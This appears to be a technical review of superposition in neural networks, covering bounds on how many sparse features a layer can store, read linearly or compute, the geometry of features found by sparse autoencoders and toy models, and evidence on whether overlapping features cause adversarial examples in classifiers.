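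Specifying which 100 of a billion features are active takes about 2,500 bits. A layer with 12,288 coordinates at 8 bits each holds about 98,000 bits, so numerical precision isn't an obstacle.

However, the search takes much more computation than a single layer can do, and simpler decoders recover less. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features stored in one dimension as x = z₁ − z₂. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as the positive part of x and the second as the positive part of −x, so it is wrong only when both are active. At p = 1%, it explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains half, regardless of p.

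### How many features can a linear readout recover?

Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so features are easiest to use if they can be read with a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions this requires for m features. Each feature has a probe vector bᵢ, and its reading bᵢ·x from the activation vector x must be within ε of the true strength zᵢ for every combination of at most k features with strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and that this many are necessary up to a factor of about log k. The requirement thus grows with the square of k, whereas compressed sensing needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k.

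To show that k²·log m is enough, use each feature's own direction as its probe. The reading of feature i is then

aᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active features. If every cosine is below ε/k, the interference from k features is below ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the packing formula gives d ≈ 4k²·ln m/ε².

The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes.

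1. Make a matrix of the response of each probe bᵢ to each direction aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d.
2. By a theorem of Alon (2003), a matrix like this with only small entries off the diagonal must have high rank. If d is too small, then every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains an interfering pair, in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k.
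3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are many interfering pairs. Some probe must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those features shift the reading in the same direction. If they are all active together, the error exceeds ε.

The proof also requires the total number of features, m, to be larger than about 5k³/ε². With ε = 0.5 and k = 100 active features, m must exceed about 20 million.

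An error below 0.5 is just small enough to distinguish an active feature of strength 1 from an inactive one. At that tolerance, the packing construction fits a billion features into 12,288 dimensions if no more than six are active at once. The popular claim is correct under that condition, but a passage of text probably has more than six relevant properties.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the k² requirement. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so it can't correct a weighted sum that ranks an inactive case above an active one. Shi and colleagues' one-dimensional example is consistent with this, because its ReLU decoder fails when both features are active. Such failures are rare on average, but Garg and colleagues don't allow any.

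Feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular for a linear readout to work. Take two features in a plane with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues constructed large sets in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and a linear readout still works. This requires long vectors, because if the directions and probes all have length close to 1 and errors are small, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

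### How much interference is unavoidable?

If m features share d dimensions and m is larger than d, some of them must overlap. A bound due to Welch (1974) gives the minimum overlap. Take m vectors of length 1, and let G be the matrix of their inner products.

1. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m.
2. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least d·(m/d)² = m²/d.
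3. This sum equals the sum of all squared entries of G. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m²/d − m for the overlaps.
4. There are m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, so the mean squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.0156. For random directions it is 1/√4,096, which is only about 0.2% higher, so no arrangement can do noticeably better by this measure.

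If k features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have independent signs, the interference in a reading is typically √k times one overlap, or 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000. Interference of 0.16 is small compared with a signal of 1, but almost a million features are inactive. If the interference follows a bell curve, about 700 inactive features would have readings above 0.5, so false detections would outnumber the 100 active features. With 1,000 active features, more than 150,000 inactive ones would have readings above 0.5.

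Once the number of features m is much larger than the width d, the typical overlap hardly depends on m. This helps explain why the forum post *how much superposition is there* found far less interference among 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions (typical overlap 0.011) than among 100,000 concepts in 768 dimensions (0.036). Adding features still creates more chances for a false detection, and having more of them *active* at once adds noise to every reading.

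The 0.0156 minimum applies when each feature's probe is its own direction. Other probes can reduce the mean squared error, mostly by shrinking every reading towards zero. Shi and colleagues show that if all features vary equally and independently, no linear readout can explain more than d/m of their variance on average, which is 0.4% in this example. A feature that is rarely active contributes little variance, so it can stand out when active even if a linear probe explains little of its variance. Low explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

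### Worst-case and typical combinations

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved that a linear readout can work with a number of dimensions proportional to k, which seems to contradict the k² lower bound. Vompa first fixes which k features are active and then draws all the directions at random. Without other noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

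d ≥ 2k·ln(2m/δ)/ε²

Both results are correct, but they have different requirements. Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every combination of k features, including the one whose overlaps all shift a reading the same way. For a given combination and random directions, most of the overlaps cancel, so the total interference grows like √k instead of k. Keeping it below ε then takes a number of dimensions proportional to k.

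The difference is large in the example with a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The 100 features that overlap most with any given feature have an average cosine of about 0.062 with it. If all 100 are active, they shift its reading by 6.2, compared with 0.16 for 100 features chosen at random. Such a combination always exists, but there are so many combinations that a random one is extremely unlikely to resemble it. Averaging Vompa's bound over combinations also shows that most random sets of directions work for nearly all combinations.

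The table gives the number of active features that each formula allows for a billion features in 12,288 dimensions. For the linear readouts, ε is 0.5. The last row assumes a constant of 2, which is about right for random directions and a typical combination.

| Decoder and requirement | Dimensions that are enough | Active features allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, every combination | 4k²·ln m/ε² | 6 |
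| Linear, a given combination with 99% probability | 2k·ln(2m/δ)/ε² | 59 |
| Compressed-sensing search, a typical combination | about 2k·ln(m/k) | about 400 |

Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, using 40,000 trials for each setting. A bell-curve estimate of the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. The simulations used random directions and chose the active features at random, so they test the formula but not whether its assumptions hold for networks.

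Real features don't occur in random combinations. "Christmas" and "December" often appear together, and a network could give them similar directions so that the presence of one strengthens the reading of the other. But this could cause errors on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". The better guide, linear or quadratic growth in k, therefore depends on which features occur together and whether training arranges their directions as if at random.

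### How many features can a layer compute?

Even if exponentially many features are readable, a next layer with n units has only n weighted sums, so it can't read each feature separately. It also has to compute new features from the old ones. In a lesson on how language models might store facts, the mathematics education channel 3Blue1Brown uses one direction for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan, and a third for basketball. To recall the sport, the network has to detect that both names are present, which is a logical AND. A single ReLU unit can do this by computing max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), but then each AND needs its own unit.

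Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that units can be shared, but only to a limited extent. They considered networks that can compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs, given suitable parameters. There are at least M! orderings, and each needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(M!) bits, or about M·log₂ M. A network with a fixed number of layers, n units per layer and a few bits per weight has about n² bits of parameters. So n must be at least of order √(M·log M), and M can be at most of order n²/log n.

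A similar bound holds if the network may err on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is less than one half. One setting of the parameters could then work for several similar lists, so the proof counts only lists that differ from each other on many inputs.

Ignoring constants, n²/log n is about 10 million for n = 12,288. This is about a millionth of the number of directions that fit with cosines below 0.1. Unlike the number of directions, this limit comes from the number of parameters and would be the same if features didn't overlap at all.

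Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that need only about √M·log M units. Their construction for ANDs whose inputs appear in few other ANDs works as follows.

1. Assign each AND a random set of units, and send both of its inputs to all of them.
2. Give each unit a bias of −1, so that it responds only if at least two of its inputs are active.
3. Average over the AND's units, which dilutes false signals from overlapping sets.
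4. Encode the results in a new set of overlapping directions, and set small values to zero.

The last step removes the noise completely, so many such computations can run in sequence. This version assumes at most two active inputs. For v active inputs, the number of units grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m, which is more than 10³² for v = 100. The lower bound already holds with two active inputs, so it applies much more widely than the construction that nearly matches it.

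Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, seem to beat the lower bound. They showed that a layer with about √m units can compute all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs of m sparse features, even when the input features overlap. (Their theorem gives √m up to logarithmic factors, but the abstract gives m^(2/3).) The number of outputs therefore grows almost as the fourth power of the layer's width. In their construction, each unit reads a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are active. A probe reads the AND of two features by averaging all the units connected to both.

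The two results concern different quantities. The network of Hänni and colleagues always computes the same function, so its parameters don't need to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Selecting particular ANDs takes a separate probe for each, which isn't counted in the layer's width. The logarithmic factors are also huge. With non-overlapping inputs, the required width includes a factor of log m to the eighth power, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features.

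Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. Detecting an AND with a probe in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it or that later layers use it.

Experiments with small networks suggest that training doesn't always find computations that share units. Shi and colleagues review work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained a layer of 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When they penalized the squared error, the network computed only half of the features. When they penalized the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, the network spread the errors over all 100. Each feature then used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. An earlier network had seemed to achieve a lower squared error than computing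 only half of the features would, but this advantage disappeared when other researchers removed a term that the network's design had accidentally added to the task.

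## Do trained networks arrange features as random directions would be?

On average, the directions researchers have extracted from language models interfere with one another about as much as random directions would, typically to within 10%. But trained networks don't place features independently. Related features get overlapping directions, and some concepts, such as the day of the week, take up a plane or a curved line instead of a single direction. Random directions are therefore a fair guide to a layer's capacity and general noise level, but not to which features interfere.

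### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough for every feature direction to be visible. The input x lists the strengths of n features. Each strength is 0 with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilds it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

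The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of adjustable biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

When most features are active at once, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and does not represent the rest. As the features become sparser, it stores more than m of them, which it never does without the ReLU. As in the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension, the ReLU removes negative interference, so a negative overlap causes errors only when both features are active, which is rare when features are sparse.

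The arrangement with the lowest loss is often a pair of features with exactly opposite directions. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* stored two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity. The paper also reports triangles, which give each feature two thirds of a dimension, and pentagons, which give each two fifths. Different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) builds a general theory of the toy model on this observation.

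If directions were random, with two features per dimension, each feature would overlap slightly with all the others, and the squared overlaps would add up to about 2. In an opposite pair, the total is 1 and comes entirely from the feature's partner.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were partly specific to the toy model, where all features were independent and equally common. Making one of five features in a plane about 2.5 times as rare as the others changed the best arrangement from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature left out.

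### Interference in released dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set called a dictionary. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares 40 released sets of directions with random sets of the same size. The released sets are 24 autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from inside a language model, though the paper calls all 40 dictionaries.

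For each set, they calculated the average squared interference when the best possible linear probe reads each feature. They divided this by the Welch bound, the minimum for that number of features and dimensions. The result depends only on how evenly the features share the space, which they measured with a quantity called leverage. A feature with a dimension to itself has a leverage of 1, and two features that share a direction no other feature overlaps have a leverage of 1/2 each. The leverages of all F features add up to d, the number of dimensions.

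The best probe for feature i, scaled to respond with strength 1 to that feature, picks up a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1 from the others, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage. Adding this up over all features gives

ratio to the minimum = d/(F(F − d)) · (Σ 1/hᵢ − F)

The ratio is 1 if every leverage equals d/F, and higher if the leverages are unequal. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each have a leverage of 2/3, and the ratio is 1. If one feature has an axis to itself and the other two share the second axis, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the ratio is 1.33.

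| Set of directions | Ratio to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Random, 7 sets matched in size | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Released, 40 sets | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M, 10 layers | 1.0105 or more |
| Same training on a randomly initialised copy of the model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

Random directions already have a ratio close to the minimum of 1 because their leverages are nearly equal, so such a ratio is not evidence of learning. It also doesn't show that the features are distinguishable. If a set lists each coordinate axis ten times, every leverage is 1/10 and the ratio is exactly 1, but no decoder can tell the ten copies of an axis apart.

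All 40 released sets had a higher ratio than their random counterparts, but the differences were small. The set with the highest ratio, from a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, had about 20% more squared interference than random directions would have, or about 10% more interference in a typical reading. The number of features hardly affected the ratio. For the small model Pythia-160m, it stayed near 1.07 as the set grew from 5 to 85 features per dimension. The ratio varied more between layers of the same model.

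The last two rows of the table suggest that the excess comes from what the model has learned. The same training procedure gave lower ratios on the random copy at all ten layers, so training an autoencoder doesn't by itself make leverage this uneven. This evidence comes from a single small model. Dictionary entries that never activate also affect the leverage of all the others, although they don't change what the autoencoder computes.

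Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active at once before at least one combination makes some feature undetectable by any linear probe with a threshold. The released sets reached this guaranteed failure with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random sets did. This is a worst case over features and combinations, so it doesn't measure how often detection fails on ordinary text.

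Training can also produce better directions than random choice would. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks to store 400 features in 200 dimensions. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, a linear probe could detect even the worst-placed feature in every combination of up to 8 active features, compared with 6 for random directions. The limit fell to a single active feature when they used squared error instead. The fourth-power loss's advantage over random directions shrank with width, from 42% in 50 dimensions to 18% in 400.

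### Interpretable features from random networks

The leverage ratio separated the trained SmolLM2 from its random copy, but a common test of dictionaries can't do the same. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. A language model described each dictionary entry in words, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the entry was active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

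A random network still turns different words into different activations, so the activations keep structure from the text. An autoencoder can then find a direction that responds to one word or a few similar ones.

Shi and colleagues cite a related result by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The fact that people can describe a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned it. Better evidence comes from changing the activation along the feature's direction and measuring how the output changes.

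### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained the toy model on features that depend on one another. If two features always appeared together, the model made their directions perpendicular when it had enough dimensions and placed them side by side when it didn't. If two features never appeared together, it made their directions opposite.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with real word statistics. Each feature was one of 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of them occurred in a Wikipedia passage. The network was the same as in the toy model, with up to 1,000 dimensions.

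Related words got overlapping directions, and the overlap often helped the network reconstruct them. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised the network's output for "Beatles". Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias removed most of the false signal.

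In the simplest case, the words vary in only m independent ways, and a layer with m dimensions can represent every passage exactly by keeping those m directions. The reading of each word comes partly from the word itself and partly from the words that accompany it, whose interference supplies the missing part of the signal. This solution has a total squared weight of only m, compared with about 10,000 for storing each of 10,000 words at full strength. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, therefore favours overlap between related words.

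How correlations between features affect their arrangement depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues gave a network 12 artificial features correlated in a circle, like months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it made all the directions perpendicular.

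If directions were random, training the same network twice would give unrelated sets of angles. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this by training ten small classifiers for each kind of data and comparing the cosines between every pair of class directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' lists of cosines was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.80 when correlations linked all the inputs. Correlated data can therefore largely determine which directions overlap.

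### Categories and subcategories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models build specific concepts from general ones. The vector for "mammal" would be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector. They found this pattern for hundreds of categories in Google's Gemma.

Independent random directions wouldn't produce this result. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were random and equally long, the difference between them would have a cosine of about −0.71 with the "animal" vector, whereas the proposal predicts 0. The result suggests that the "mammal" vector contains the "animal" vector. Part of the match could come from how the researchers estimated the vectors, because they used lists of words, and every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list.

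*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises a second part of the proposal as the claim that the members of a category form a simplex, the general name for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. This part is less informative because random directions would also form simplices. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds such shapes for Germanic languages, roughly perpendicular to a direction for the whole family. It also finds that similar languages lie closer together, which is more informative.

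*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts a finding known as neural collapse, in which the classes of an image classifier end up at the corners of a regular simplex in the last layer. In the ideal form with ten classes, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/9. Ten random directions in 512 dimensions would instead have cosines scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.044.

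### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that each feature is a single direction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features if they vary independently, but a position on a circle can't be split this way because its two coordinates constrain each other.

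To find such features, they grouped autoencoder dictionary entries by cosine similarity and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. The groups for all three ranked among the 28 most irreducible of 1,000.

Random directions would almost never give the right order, because there are 360 ways to order seven points around a loop and about 20 million for twelve points.

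Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. In its early layers, they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about the level of guessing, so a model can have the circle without it being useful for this task. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that models can represent such concepts in a circle without using it for the arithmetic.

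Word statistics can explain the circles. In Wikipedia, January appears more often with February and December than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns of variation are a sine and a cosine of the month's position, which together trace a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the raw word counts and in their trained network. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) develops this explanation, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a similar one for categories.

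Circles and maps can also arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities appeared together equally often. The network still learned a map, because calculating the direction requires coordinates.

### Is the space between the days empty?

A smooth circle through the seven days of the week suggests that the points between them also have meanings, such as late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, because phrases like "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found little meaning in the points between days.

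They moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect near the end of the network. Steps near a day had a small effect and steps between days had a large one, so the response resembled a staircase. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather shifted it by similar amounts, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence didn't make clear which of two days was meant, the activation usually moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction.

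The weekdays therefore behave like seven separate directions in a particular order. This fits the usual picture of one direction per feature better than a continuous circle would, although the directions are clearly not independent. Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete, so concepts that vary continuously may behave differently.

A clearer example of a curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and its activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a winding curve. Six dimensions capture about 95% of the variation. The curve takes up far fewer dimensions than the 150 needed to give each count its own perpendicular direction, and it keeps neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a straight line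 would. Several of an autoencoder's dictionary entries each cover a stretch of the curve, so one quantity looks like a group of separate features.

Small groups of related words can lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, even when a model's vocabulary as a whole does not. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the vectors that represent words and word fragments in several open models. Near a point on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within distance r should grow roughly like r^d. The counts around some words departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain.

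### What related features do to noise and capacity

A layer's average interference can be close to what random directions would give even if the layer contains many groups of related features, because related pairs are a tiny share of all pairs. With a million features in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to about 244. Ten related features, each with a cosine of 0.5 to that feature, would add only 2.5, or about 1%.

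The relatives matter much more when they are active. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1, including all ten relatives. If the probe is the feature's own direction, the relatives shift its reading by 5, while the other 90 features typically add an error of 0.15. The total error is far larger than it would be if all the directions were random, and features that often occur together are most likely to cause it.

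A better probe can avoid most of this error, as in the constructions of Garg and colleagues. If the ten related features also have cosines of 0.5 with one another, a probe perpendicular to all of them removes the shift of 5 and raises the remaining error only from 0.15 to about 0.20. So capacity estimates based on random directions can still be roughly right for a network with many related features, provided later layers read those features with suitable probes.

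## Does overlap between features cause adversarial examples?

Overlap between features can cause adversarial examples in small networks designed to have it, but nobody has shown that it is a major cause in ordinary image classifiers. In one experiment, reducing the average overlap between class directions by 80% barely changed the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

### How interference could add up

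Few features are active on ordinary inputs, and a negative bias can remove most of the interference between overlapping features. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each change to shift the reading in the same direction.

Suppose all directions have length 1, and feature j has an overlap of εⱼ with the feature under attack. If the changes to all the features have a total Euclidean length of η, the most effective attack makes each change proportional to its overlap. This shifts the reading by

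η√(1 + Σ εⱼ²)

When m features share d dimensions evenly, changing the features by a vector of length η can shift the reading of one feature by up to η√(m/d). With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a change of length 0.1 can shift the reading by up to 1.56, even though the target feature itself changes by only 0.006 and a typical other feature by 0.0001. Without overlap, the largest possible shift is 0.1.

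The squared error therefore grows in proportion to m/d, the number of features per dimension. This is consistent with an experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked m/d. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the damage also builds up from layer to layer and that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

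The calculation assumes that an attacker can adjust every feature separately. This is true in the toy model, whose inputs are the features. In an image network, the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects many features.

### Three classes in a plane

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026; titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* in the October 2025 version) studies the same mechanism in a classifier. Each input gives the amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into m dimensions, then reads each class's score along that class's direction.

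If three classes have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), an input with evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others gets scores of 1, 0 and 0.71. The smallest change that makes classes 1 and 3 tie, at 0.96, alters the evidence for the three classes by −0.13, +0.31 and +0.13, a total length of 0.36. The largest part of this change is extra evidence for class 2. A slightly larger change switches the network's output to class 3, but the evidence is then about 0.87, 0.31 and 0.13, so the correct answer is still clearly class 1.

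With three perpendicular directions, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71, which would make the evidence for classes 1 and 3 truly equal. Overlap helps the attacker here by reducing the initial difference between the two scores from 1 to 0.29, even though it also reduces the rate at which an attack can change that difference, from 1.41 to 0.82.

The best attack depends on the arrangement of the directions as well as their number. In this network, the best attack for raising class 2's score relative to class 1's does not change the evidence for class 3. If the third direction were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the best attack would change the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

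### Removing overlap from the toy classifier

Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks with 6 to 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. The attacks they found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps. This is weak evidence that overlap matters, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a gradient search would follow it with or without overlap. A search that used no gradients reached a cosine similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes.

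When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack succeeded only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. The extra dimensions also let the network compute the correct rule exactly, and a perfect classifier can't have adversarial examples under this definition. So the experiment shows that compression caused the failures, but it doesn't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the network being unable to represent the rule.

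The researchers also varied the number of classes at a fixed width. The table gives accuracy under attacks of size 0.2.

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply as more classes share each dimension, but adding classes also changes the task, since each input can be mistaken for more classes. Even when there is one class per dimension, so that features don't need to overlap, accuracy is lower with five classes than with two.

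Another test kept the width and the number of classes fixed and forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. As predicted, attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This shows which inputs an attack uses, but not whether less overlap makes the whole network more robust, because the remaining classes had to share one fewer dimension.

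### Why attacks transfer between networks

Stevinson and colleagues propose that adversarial attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, 5% of attacks transferred between independently trained networks. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%, and correlating all of them in a circle raised it to 98%.

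They also proved that two networks share the same best attacks if one network's directions are a rotation of the other's. In this linear model, two such networks compute exactly the same scores, so every attack must transfer. Correlations in the data also led separate training runs to nearly the same classifier, which is a more informative result.

The same attack can also work on different networks for other reasons. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, when training points are nearly perpendicular, a single perturbation works against every two-layer network that training might produce.

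### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition and robustness in turn, using the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When they made the features sparser, superposition increased and the networks became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks harder to attack and reduced the number of features per dimension. Average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

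Adversarial training also changes what a network stores, so the second result doesn't show that less overlap made the networks robust. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, even where an ordinary network kept all 100.

The weak features never exceeded a strength of 0.2, while the permitted attack had a length of about 0.9 or more. An attacker could therefore erase or fake a weak feature even if it had a dimension to itself. Robust training would favor dropping such features whether or not they overlap with others, so the reduced overlap may be only a side effect.

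To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with adversarial attacks of different strengths. They couldn't measure overlap directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as evidence that the more robust networks have less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation.

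However, reconstruction also gets easier if fewer features are active at once. An autoencoder limited to 32 active entries would poorly reconstruct a layer with 500 perpendicular features all active at once, even though those features don't overlap. Adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as ordinary images in the last stage of the network. This fits the interference hypothesis, but an autoencoder might need more entries for any activations unlike those in its training data.

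Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and found that adversarial training could raise or lower their measure. Let pᵢ be entry i's share of the total activation across many inputs. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 10 if ten entries are equally active and 1 if one entry accounts for all the activation. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

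| Networks | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Rose, to as much as double |
| Small networks, ten classes | Fell, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fell for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Rose, even for ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rose, up to fourfold |

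F generally rose with easy tasks or wide networks and fell with hard tasks or narrow networks. When the researchers reduced ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, F no longer rose in the late layers. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10 and F might fall on ImageNet too.

These results contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features. They are weaker evidence against the claim that overlap causes vulnerability, because F measures how evenly the network uses its features, not the angles between them. In a layer with 100 units, F could rise from 20 to 40 while all the feature directions stayed perpendicular to one another.

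Autoencoder errors can also change F. With a weak sparsity penalty, Bereska and colleagues found that F kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several entries. They used the same settings for all the networks in the robustness experiments, but this helps only if adversarial training doesn't make features easier to split. They say that the causal link between superposition and robustness has not yet been established.

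### Reducing overlap in image classifiers

To test real images without an autoencoder, Stevinson and colleagues used the last layer, where the weights give each class's direction exactly. They inserted a narrow layer just before it and varied the width. The overlaps between these directions predict how an attack that turns a truck into a car, for example, should change the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10.

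Much of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. Any attack that moves the activation from the truck direction towards the car direction must change the other scores in the predicted pattern, and in two dimensions the activation has few other ways to move. The result describes what successful attacks do to the last layer, but doesn't explain why tiny changes to pixels can move the activation so far.

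The same experiments provide a better test of the causal claim. The attacks in the table changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions before the last layer | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
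| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

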